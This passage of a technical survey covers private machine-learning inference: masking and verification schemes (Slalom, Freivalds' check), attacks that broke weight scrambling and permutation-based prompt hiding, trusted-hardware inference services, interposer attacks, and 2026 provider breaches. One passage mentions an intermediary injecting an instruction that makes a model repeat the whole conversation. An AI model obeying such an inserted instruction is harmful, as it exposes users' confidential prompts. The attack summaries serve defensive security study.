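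Muse prevents the attack by attaching a tag to each of the client's pieces. Suppose the client's piece is 5, and the company has two secret numbers, 37 and 12. The client receives the tag 5 × 37 + 12 = 197 without learning either secret number. If the client later claims its piece is 6, it needs the tag 234, which it can't calculate without knowing the 37. With large enough numbers, a guess would almost never succeed.

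The tags alone are not enough, because oblivious transfer cannot check that a client requests the labels that match its real piece. Muse replaces this step with conditional disclosure of secrets, a protocol that gives the client the labels for the garbled circuit only if the piece and its tag match. After that, the garbled circuit prevents the client from changing its input.

Compared with a similar semi-honest protocol, Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the offline phase, where, according to the slides, Muse takes about 2.2 times as long as Delphi and sends 20 times as much data. Muse is still 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later developed SIMC, which aims to provide the same protection nearly as efficiently as a semi-honest protocol.

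Muse protects the company from the clinic, but it assumes that the company is semi-honest, so a malicious company could still attack the clinic. In Delphi's design, the company builds the garbled circuits, and the clinic can't see what they compute. A malicious company could build one that leaves out the clinic's mask. The clinic's software would then send back an unmasked intermediate value computed from the scan, and nothing in the protocol would alert the clinic.

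## Using an untrusted accelerator with masked data: Slalom and scrambling schemes

The clinic and the company can avoid Delphi's garbled circuits and heavy traffic if the cloud's machine contains one small component they both trust. In 2018 this component was usually an enclave, the form of trusted execution environment (TEE) built into Intel's SGX processors. SGX users have to trust only the processor and the program inside the enclave (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021, *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*).

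Enclaves were slow, however. With MobileNet, a compact image classifier, an enclave processed 16 images per second and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) processed 900. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, divided the work between the two. The enclave computes the nonlinear functions, which make up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a large image classifier. It sends the linear layers to a GPU in the same machine, which an attacker may control. (Some newer GPUs have protected modes of their own, which the next section covers.)

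### One masked layer

Suppose the scan is two numbers, *x* = (5, 4), and the weights *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The correct result is *Wx* = (14, 17). All arithmetic is modulo 101.

Before the scan arrives, the enclave picks a random mask *r* = (60, 83) and computes *Wr* = (1, 6). When it receives the scan, it sends the GPU *x* + *r* = (65, 87). The GPU multiplies this by *W* and returns (15, 23). The enclave subtracts *Wr* and gets (14, 17). It then applies ReLU and uses a new mask for the next layer.

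The pair (65, 87) reveals nothing about the scan to the GPU because it fits every possible scan equally well, like the masked numbers in a Beaver triple. This is a one-time pad, and as before, each mask is safe to use only once. Slalom generates its masks from a short secret seed, so its security also depends on the generator. Sharma and Chen (2020) note in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* that many larger protocols use random masks as an auxiliary tool because they add so little overhead.

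Slalom multiplies fractions by 256, rounds them and works modulo 2²⁴ − 3. The rounding reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### Freivalds' check

The GPU could still return a wrong product. Slalom detects this with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether a matrix *C* really equals *AB*, the enclave picks a random list of numbers *s* and tests whether

*A*(*Bs*) = *Cs*.

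For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this takes 3*n*² multiplications, while computing *AB* in the usual way takes *n*³. With *n* = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose the GPU returns a matrix *C* with 21 instead of 20. The enclave picks *s* = (3, 7) and computes *Bs* = (6, 38), then *A*(*Bs*) = (82, 170). But *Cs* is (82, 177), so the enclave rejects the result.

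In this example the error escapes detection only if the second number in *s* is 0. If the enclave picks each number from 0 to 9, that happens one time in ten. Spreading errors over more entries doesn't raise this chance. For any wrong entry in *C*, once the other numbers in *s* are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies that entry can make the errors in its row cancel out. A wrong product therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of values to choose from, and *k* independent checks reduce this bound to 1/|*S*|*ᵏ*.

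Slalom checks each layer twice, each time drawing random values from about a million possibilities, so an error in one layer goes undetected less than once in a trillion times. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh put the GPU's chance of getting any wrong result accepted at less than one in 22 billion.

Because the weights stay fixed during inference, the enclave can do part of the check in advance. In the masked layer above, it multiplies *s* = (3, 7) by *W* once and stores (13, 24). It then compares 3 × 14 + 7 × 17 with 13 × 5 + 24 × 4, which both equal 161. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this comparison takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The enclave can reuse *s* but must keep it secret. If the GPU had *s*, it could add (7, −3) to the result and still pass the check.

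### Speed and limits

Tramèr and Boneh measured how much faster Slalom was than running the whole network in the enclave. They used a desktop Intel processor and an Nvidia Titan XP:

| Network | Checks only | Masks and checks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

The simplified MobileNet omits some nonlinear functions so that the enclave can check two convolutions at once. MobileNet gains less than VGG16 because it was designed to do little computation per layer, and the enclave must still handle every input and output. The ResNet figures with masks come from a preliminary version that did all the required computation but lacked correct values of *Wr*. The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even VGG16 ran at no more than about a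 fifth of its unprotected speed.

These speeds exclude the preparation. Computing *Wr* takes as much work as the layer itself, and the enclave or another trusted machine must do it for every future scan. VGG16 needs 13.6 million of these stored numbers per image, so at four bytes each, a thousand scans would take up 54 gigabytes. Delphi's offline phase has the same drawback for busy services.

The GPU also has access to the weights. This is acceptable if the model is public or its owner runs the machine, but the company in the running example would expose its weights to the cloud operator.

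Training is harder still because the weights change after every batch, which soon makes a stored *Wr* and the stored part of Freivalds' check useless. Rounding is also more difficult because the weights vary more in size during training. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem.

### Masks from a small stock

Later systems tried to reduce the preparation by storing a few masks and combining them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this breaks the protection.

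Suppose the enclave stores the single mask (1, 2) and multiplies it by a new random number *α* each time. The GPU receives (*x*₁ + *α*, *x*₂ + 2*α*). It can double the first number and subtract the second to get 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, whatever *α* was. Storing more masks reduces the number of combinations that leak this way, but a layer of a language model has thousands of numbers and the enclave has room for only a small number of masks.

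Saini and colleagues attacked TransLinkGuard, a system for companies that install their language models on customers' machines. The system shuffles the weights and keeps the correct order in the TEE. They used the leak to recover the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and the attack also worked on models with 405 billion weights.

Soter and TSQP use a check that takes less computation than Freivalds' check, but the same shortcut defeats it. They mix test inputs with the real data and compare the GPU's answers on the tests with known results. They build every test from a fixed set of ten stored inputs. An attacker who controls the GPU and works out which combinations these inputs can produce can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

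### Leaving part of the network outside

If the company installs its classifier on the clinic's own computer, the scan never leaves the building, but the clinic can copy the weights. Running the whole network in a TEE would prevent this but could take up to 50 times as long. Several systems therefore protect only the part considered sensitive and run the rest on the GPU.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such systems. The attacker downloads a public model with the same structure and replaces its weights with the protected network's wherever those are exposed. The attacker then uses the protected network to label some images, fewer than 1% of the number in its training data, and trains the copy on those labels. The attacker then uses the copy to guess whether particular images were in the protected network's training data.

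They ran the attack on 12 combinations of network and dataset. These are the results for ResNet-18 on photographs in ten classes:

| System | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy | Correct guesses about training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 70.4% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.9% | 66.6% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 59.1% |
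| Soter | Random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 52.7% |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers; weights outside are scrambled | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| Full protection | Whole network | 19.9% | 50.0% |

In the last column, 50% is the accuracy of random guessing. ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, because the attacker could recover 95% of its scrambled weights. Protecting more layers helps, but reduces the benefit of using the GPU. The four systems with adjustable settings had to keep between 82% and 95% of the computation in the TEE on average to make copying as hard as with full protection.

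These systems fail because training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so every part of it contains some private information. The attack needs a suitable public model, so a network trained from scratch would be harder to copy this way. However, many companies start from a public model because it saves data and money.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a fix, TEESlice, which divides the network before training. It starts with a public model that is never trained on the private data and adds small private layers, which it trains and then keeps in the TEE. The GPU runs only the public part, using one-time masks and Freivalds' check as in Slalom. Exposing the weights to the GPU, a problem in Slalom, doesn't matter here because those weights were already public.

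In the same test, the attacker's copy of a TEESlice network reached 31.4% accuracy, and the attacker's guesses about training images were right half the time. The TEE did about 5% of the computation on average, and the network lost little accuracy. ResNet-18 ran about six to eight times as fast as it did entirely inside the TEE, though the unprotected version was still far faster.

### Scrambled weights

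Other designers kept the whole fine-tuned network on the GPU and tried to improve the scrambling. Most of their schemes rescale and shuffle the columns of each weight matrix, which the TEE can easily undo.

Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the company's fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). The company multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (2.7, 6.3) and (6.2, 1.8). In (2.7, 6.3), the second number is 2.3 times the first. This is close to the ratio of 2 in the public column (1, 2) and far from the ratio of 1/3 in (3, 1), which reveals the original order. The columns can be matched this way because scaling preserves a column's direction and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly.

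In 2025, Wang and colleagues used this method, which they called ArrowMatch, to break five schemes. They also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each of the other columns by adding a different multiple of one secret column to it. They argued that undoing this was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind homomorphic encryption.

About a year after ArrowCloak was proposed as a repair, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that its security argument ran in the wrong direction. ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their own problem to look like LWE, whereas a security proof would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE.

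Liu and colleagues also built an attack, because this flaw alone didn't mean that the scheme was easy to break. Every column contains some multiple of the same secret column, so all the columns have a component in the same direction. Without querying the protected model, the attack finds this direction, removes it and matches what remains to the public model. It recovered the correct order of 99.92% to 100% of the columns, and the rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

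Using more secret columns helps somewhat. In BERT-base, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs with 64 secret columns, but on only 48.05% with 512, which is no better than guessing on this two-class test. However, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order, and each additional secret column increases the TEE's storage and computation.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) proposes the latest repair. It describes the earlier scrambling schemes in a single algebraic form, derives a general attack on them, and adds two new operations to block that attack. The paper is recent, so other researchers have had little time to attack the new operations.

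### Shuffling the states of a language model

Some schemes protect the prompt by shuffling the numbers a language model computes from it. The model represents each token by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. ReLU acts on each number separately, and softmax doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so a server can compute both on shuffled numbers without the slow secret comparisons of multi-party computation (MPC).

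*PermLLM* (2024) combines secret sharing with such shuffles and reports private inference within 3 seconds over a long-distance network for ChatGLM-6B, which has over 6 billion weights. PUMA, which doesn't use shuffling, needed minutes for a model of similar size. Two other schemes, STIP and Centaur, also show shuffled states to one of the parties. All three shuffling schemes rely on the enormous number of possible orders. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, that number has over 13,000 digits.

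*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can recover the prompt by guessing one token at a time, without searching through the possible permutations. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, and its states after one layer are (1, 4, 2) for "yes", (3, 0, 5) for "no" and (2, 2, 6) for "stop". The server receives the shuffled state (4, 2, 1). Sorting it gives (1, 2, 4), which matches only the sorted state for "yes". The server then runs the model on "yes" followed by each possible second word to find the second word in the same way, and continues through the prompt.

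This works because most language models read text in one direction, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a prompt of *N* tokens takes at most *VN* guesses instead of *Vᴺ*. Shuffling the tokens as well doesn't help much, since only one of the states can belong to a first token, only one to a second token that follows it, and so on.

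The same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the attacker accepts a close match. The attacker can also try likely words first, which reduces the search to around 100 guesses per token. The first version of *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) reports that a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes to recover. The tests used 1,000 prompts and six layers. With both the numbers and the tokens shuffled, the attack perfectly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

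The attacker in these tests is semi-honest and has a copy of the model's weights. STIP and Centaur give the server only shuffled weights and withhold the token embedding table. Thomas and colleagues point out that in many models this table is the same as the last layer, which the server has. If the two differ, the server can collect the table's entries by watching repeated requests.

STIP and Centaur also offered a statistical proof that, on average, a shuffled state is no more strongly correlated with the original state than a single number calculated from the original with random weights. But an attacker with a list of candidate tokens can still identify a token from a single number, as long as different tokens give different numbers.

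The attack still worked at layer 26, so using a deeper layer doesn't solve the problem either. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, by Dong, Meng and colleagues, also disputes the common belief that nobody can recover a prompt from a model's deep layers. The forms of added noise that Thomas and colleagues tested failed to stop the attack too.

Thomas and colleagues propose a replacement, Cascade, which divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties so that none of them sees the whole sequence of hidden states. They report that it withstands their attack and earlier ones while remaining efficient. Its guarantee is weaker than the simulation definition gives, because the parties see real hidden states, and it fails if the parties pool those states. Other researchers continue to work on scrambling, for example in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical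 Report)* (2026), which cites the attack.

### Mixing training images

InstaHide, a 2020 scheme, was meant to let a client send images to a hired trainer without revealing them. In its strongest version, it blends two private images with four public ones in random proportions, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The trainer runs an ordinary training program on the resulting images. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to search through the possible combinations of public images. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

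*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) broke InstaHide without such a search. The attack removed the sign flips by taking the absolute value of every pixel. It then trained a neural network to tell whether two blends shared a private image, with 91% accuracy, and used the network's results to group the blends. Within a group, the shared image stays the same while the others vary, so the effects of the others largely average out. The labels revealed the blending proportions because InstaHide blends labels in the same proportions as images.

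InstaHide's designers had published a challenge of 5,000 blends made from 100 private images, and each image was in about 100 of the blends. The attack recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 images in under an hour.

The designers had suggested increasing security by using more public images in each blend or by releasing fewer blends. Using more public images makes the attack easier, because their average becomes more predictable. Carlini and colleagues developed another attack for the case where each private image appears in only one blend. This attack needs access to the collection of public images. In a test with three public images per blend, it identified all three in 69% of cases and could then subtract them to reveal the private image.

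They also proved that no encoding of this kind can be as private as encryption. Suppose an ordinary training program can learn from the encoded data to classify new examples slightly better than chance. Then an attacker can choose two datasets of *n* examples that differ in only one example, and guess which of them the client encoded. The guess is correct with probability at least 1/2 + *c*/*n*, for some constant *c* > 0. The advantage over chance is small for a large dataset, but cryptographers require it to be negligible. In a second theorem, they showed that the attacker's advantage is much larger for encodings that work for many different classification tasks.

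The theorems don't rule out an encoding that stops attackers from reconstructing whole images. They also don't apply to training under homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, because the attacker in the proof runs the training program and looks at the resulting model. A server that trains on encrypted data can't read the model it gets.

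## Running the whole model in protected hardware: Private Cloud Compute and later services

Slalom divided the network between two processors because enclaves were slow and graphics processors (GPUs) had no protection. Nvidia's H100, which shipped in 2023, has a protected mode, so a provider can now run an entire language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) at close to normal speed. The program inside works on readable data, so the clinic relies on the hardware and the software inside it to prevent anyone else from reading the data.

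### The path of one request

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to summarise a patient's record. When the provider's machine starts, a program inside the TEE generates a public key and a secret key, and does not share the secret key. The clinic's software sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor replies with an attestation that contains this number, the machine's public key and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the attestation with a key held in the chip, which the chipmaker vouches for.

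The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions, and encrypts the record with the public key. In the usual setup described in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), resellers and other machines then pass the encrypted request to a proxy program inside the TEE. The proxy decrypts the request and hands it to the program that runs the model. The answer goes back encrypted.

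The random number stops the provider from replaying an old attestation. The signed statement must also include the public key. Otherwise, the provider could send its own key with a genuine attestation from a protected machine, and then read the record.

Customers can leave some of the checking to others. In Cohere's service, a proxy on the customer's side checks machines with AMD processors, and Intel's attestation service checks those with Intel processors (Cohere, *Remote Attestation*). Using Intel's service requires trusting it, but a customer using an Intel chip already depends on Intel.

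### What the clinic has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that could expose the data if it were faulty or malicious. Here it includes the processor, its firmware and all the software inside the TEE. It excludes the cloud operator's software, even though that software manages the machine.

Memory encryption prevents the operator's software from reading the protected program's data. The processor encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, using keys that never leave the processor. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, someone who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Intel's SGX protected a single program this way. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary software can run there unchanged, but the trusted computing base then includes the operating system.

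The fingerprint comes from measured boot. As the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it and adds the result to a register that software can update but not overwrite. In a toy version, each update multiplies the register by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the last three digits. If the measurements are 412 for the firmware, 87 for the operating system and 650 for the model program, the register goes from 0 to 412, then 971, then 447. If the operating system's measurement were 88 instead, the register would end at 454 and the clinic's software would refuse the connection. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function, and nobody knows a feasible way to make different software produce the same result.

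A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what the program does. Outsiders can read published source code, but the company could add something before compiling it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare fingerprints. A 2016 conference talk showed that an attacker could also have altered the build software for some SGX enclaves, because it was downloaded over an unencrypted connection.

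Public logs address the risk that a provider shows auditors one version of its software and runs another. The provider records the fingerprint of every software version in a log where any deletion can be detected, and the client accepts only fingerprints in the log. The provider can still run a malicious version, but doing so leaves a public record.

### Protected GPUs and their cost

Most systems use two TEEs, one in the main processor and one in the GPU. The processor's TEE decrypts the request, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it over a link that the operator controls. In protected mode, the GPU turns off debugging and performance measurements that could reveal data, and signs its own attestation. A GPU without this mode can be attached to the main processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the data then crosses the link unencrypted.

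Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that protection added less than 1% to the response time of an H100 GPU running Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The test used an unaudited research prototype. A small model with short prompts would probably slow down more, because the GPU does less calculation for each number that crosses the encrypted link. The slowdown is still far smaller than that of Bel-0's homomorphic encryption, and Cohere charges its customers nothing extra for protected hardware.

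### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. It must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards; technical means must enforce every guarantee; administrators must not be able to bypass the guarantees; attackers must not be able to target a particular user; and outsiders must be able to verify that the system meets these requirements.

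To meet the first two requirements, Apple built servers around its own chips and a cut-down version of its phone operating system. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and it can't load more code while running. It deletes a request's data after answering. In case some data remains on the disk, the chip creates new random encryption keys for the disk at every restart and never saves them, which makes data written before the restart unreadable. The servers also regularly discard the areas of memory that have handled user data.

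The third requirement makes a data centre harder to run, because administrators normally log in to a faulty machine to inspect it. Apple removed the remote login and debugging tools, and the servers have no general logging mechanism, only a fixed set of audited measurements. The lack of general logging would also have prevented the marketplace sellers from switching on request logs.

For the fourth requirement, Apple assumes that someone may eventually break into a server, and tries to ensure that the intruder can't steer a chosen person's requests there. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. The device must also prove that it is allowed to use the service, and Apple uses blind signatures so that this proof doesn't reveal whose device it is.

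Suppose Apple's public numbers are 33 and 3, its secret number is 7, and the device has a random token of 5. A valid signature is 5⁷ modulo 33, which is 14. To hide the token from Apple, the device multiplies it by 2³ and sends the result modulo 33, which is 7. Apple signs this by computing 7⁷ modulo 33, which is 28. The device divides by 2 and gets 14, the signature on its token. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ modulo 33 is 5. When the device later shows 5 and 14, Apple knows that it signed the token for some legitimate user but can't connect it with the 7 it saw earlier.

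Only a few servers can also read each request. If Apple had 10,000 servers and a device encrypted its request to 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt 0.2% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose. Before installing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components and seals it with a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre.

For the fifth requirement, Apple publishes the software of every production version, and devices send data only to servers whose fingerprints are in the public log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of the server that researchers can run and modify on a Mac. Apple has published the source code for some security components and pays up to $1,000,000 for a serious flaw. Apple (2026) also published an outside auditor's examination of its controls over server setup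 from May 2025 to April 2026.

Outside verification of Private Cloud Compute has gaps. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing the software, so a malicious version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it. Researchers must also work mostly from compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. And Apple designs the chips, writes the software and makes the devices that check both.

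The last point became less true in 2026, when Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestations for the most sensitive components depend on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor isn't enough to forge them. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

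### Rival services and who can inspect them

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, serves a similar purpose for Google's own products. It is hard for outsiders to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, notes that Google has released neither the source code nor compiled programs to inspect. Google Cloud customers who build their own service have a better option, an encryption kit that lets their application verify the server before sending a prompt.

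Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. It uses a protected virtual machine and GPU, a public log, an outside relay and anonymous credentials, a combination that sysdesign-wiki's *TEE-for-private-AI-inference* describes as a general pattern. These methods are close to Apple's, but they run on standard server hardware. When Meta announced the service in 2025, it promised to give outside researchers access to the software.

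Cohere added protected hardware to Model Vault, its hosting service for businesses, on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment. A Cohere director told Kerner (2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*) that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't establish whether the system is verified for every request or only when it starts. A check made only at startup would miss any later change to the software. Until Cohere publishes the full serving software, as it plans to, customers can confirm which program is running more easily than they can check what it does.

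*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a private inference pilot for a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. The company lists it as an alpha version and has given no date for general release. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks for misuse and is covered in a later section.

| Service | Status | What outsiders can inspect |
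|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use | Compiled software, some source code, a test version |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use | Neither source code nor compiled software |
| Meta's Private Processing | In use | Software access promised to researchers |
| Cohere's Model Vault | On sale | Attestations now, source code planned |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Small pilot | A published design and attestations |
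| NEAR AI's cloud | On sale | Source code and deployment settings |
| Anthropic's design | Research | A published design |

### Protecting the weights as well

The services above mainly protect prompts. Anthropic's design is also meant to hide the weights from the cloud operator, which the company in the running example would want.

Outside the TEE, the weights stay encrypted. A protected machine that needs them sends its attestation and a temporary public key to a separate keyserver. If the keyserver approves the software, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with this public key and sends it back. The cloud operator can store and copy the encrypted weights but cannot read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that secure users' prompts.

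Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that keeps the program handling readable weights very small. This program, the loader, decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The rest of the model-serving software runs outside the TEE, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. Protecting prompts requires more trust than protecting weights, because a second server must first decrypt the prompts to turn them into tokens.

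Anyone who controls the keyserver can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account at its cloud provider. If the provider's standard key service holds the decryption key, the attacker can edit the service's rules and request the weights. Putting the keyserver inside the TEE prevents this but makes the keyserver harder to build. The research organisation RAND effectively requires this protection for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

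Anthropic is also considering a limit on how fast data can leave any machine with readable weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the machine could send one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days. The company describes the whole design as an early sketch. Accelerators did not yet share encrypted memory well with ordinary processors, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security. The design therefore doesn't yet exclude the operator completely.

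### Attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require someone to open the server and insert a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory chips. Earlier estimates had put the equipment at around $170,000. TEE.fail used parts that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

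The interposer captures only encrypted data, but to save time and space, the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. If the ciphertext at one address changes and later changes back, an eavesdropper knows that the original value has returned. The researchers studied these patterns while the processor handled its secret keys, and recovered the keys. Battering RAM redirected memory traffic instead of just observing it.

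TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including a version of SEV-SNP with a feature meant to stop attacks on ciphertext. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines. Stealing an attestation key is worse than exposing the data on one server, because whoever holds the key can sign false statements about other machines. The researchers ran AI programs on Nvidia GPUs without protection and still passed the checks meant to prove the programs were protected. The attack forged the evidence about the main processor beside the GPU, without breaking the GPU itself, so the clinic's software would have sent the record.

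SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. This is a reasonable answer if the clinic worries about remote hackers, but a poor one if it worries about the cloud operator, who owns the building and can open any server in it. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation that make secret tampering unlikely, but customers already relied on these before they had TEEs.

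A client can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from machines known to be in particular data centres, which is the purpose of Apple's hardware ledger. Without such a restriction, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. Home sellers like those in the Dragos test would be in a good position to do this.

Phala, a company that sells protected computing, responded to WireTap by announcing a move from Intel's SGX to TDX and Nvidia's protected mode. Within weeks of WireTap's release, TEE.fail extracted keys from TDX as well.

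Some attacks on the hardware need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists several, including CacheWarp in 2023, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Another, HyperTheft in 2024, extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. In 2025 Google found that AMD processors would accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a client can refuse to use machines whose attestation shows old firmware.

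### The failures of November 2026

None of the three failures that became public in November 2026, at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, was caused by hardware flaws. Phala's failure was a mistake in deployment. Phala was one of the providers that the Dragos canary study led to, and Miller reports that its breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

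A client that checks attestations itself should refuse a server in this state. But most of Phala's traffic came through the aggregator OpenRouter, whose customers would probably not have checked. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

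It was also Phala's second deployment failure that year. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how, on 1 June, an attacker used a bug in the company's management system to alter other customers' protected machines. Memory encryption gives little protection against an attacker who can change what the machine runs.

NEAR AI's failure was in the software inside the boundary. The company runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has an administrative route for loading new weights. Data sent to this route could run as code, so the route needed an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's settings had never required one. A proxy stood between the route and the outside world. According to Miller, an attacker found a second bug that let a request through the proxy, and ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

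NEAR AI (2026) confirmed that the attacker could have read requests, including confidential ones, while the model was processing them on one server. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories and other data from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE. The company has fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected passwords and keys.

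An attestation would not have revealed the flaw to NEAR AI's customers, because the server had loaded exactly the software it was supposed to load, and that software contained the flaw. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable model-serving code among the things its protected mode doesn't cover, along with applications that log their users' prompts.

Venice resells models that run on protected machines at other companies and advertises end-to-end encryption. The customer encrypts the prompt and sends a public key for encrypting the answer. That key travels in a header outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites the header on every request. If the clinic asked for a summary of a patient's record through Venice, someone inside Venice or a hacker on its server could replace the clinic's key with their own and decrypt the summary.

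KTibow, the researcher who reported this, added that an intermediary could also expose the prompt by inserting an instruction to repeat the whole conversation. No one has shown that either attack took place. In both cases, the protected machine would have behaved as designed, with a valid attestation, because it could not verify whose key it was using. Putting the key inside the encrypted request, protected against changes, would have prevented the swap.

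These cases don't show that protected services leak more often than ordinary ones. Miller believes that Phala was one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. That would make TEE-based providers overrepresented, since they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but three companies are too few for a comparison. NEAR AI and Phala also publish much of their software, which makes their mistakes easier to find than those of closed services.

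### Who reads the published code

Publishing software helps only if somebody competent examines it, and Miller argues that this has been done haphazardly. The only professional audit he knows of is a 2025 review of dstack, a component that both NEAR AI and Phala depend on. None of the private inference providers he looked at has a bug bounty that covers this software. Most of the examination is done by volunteers, who collect attestations and look for places where the operator could change what the machine runs, or what it can reach, without altering the fingerprint.

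The volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of the service's software since July. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. By its own account it had "recorded the open door", but it missed the flaw in the proxy and the fact that one of the routes could run code.

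Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including Miller's, had also missed the key header. Juraj Bednar (2026), who wrote two of the others, did warn in August that Venice's design guaranteed neither end-to-end encryption nor the absence of logs.

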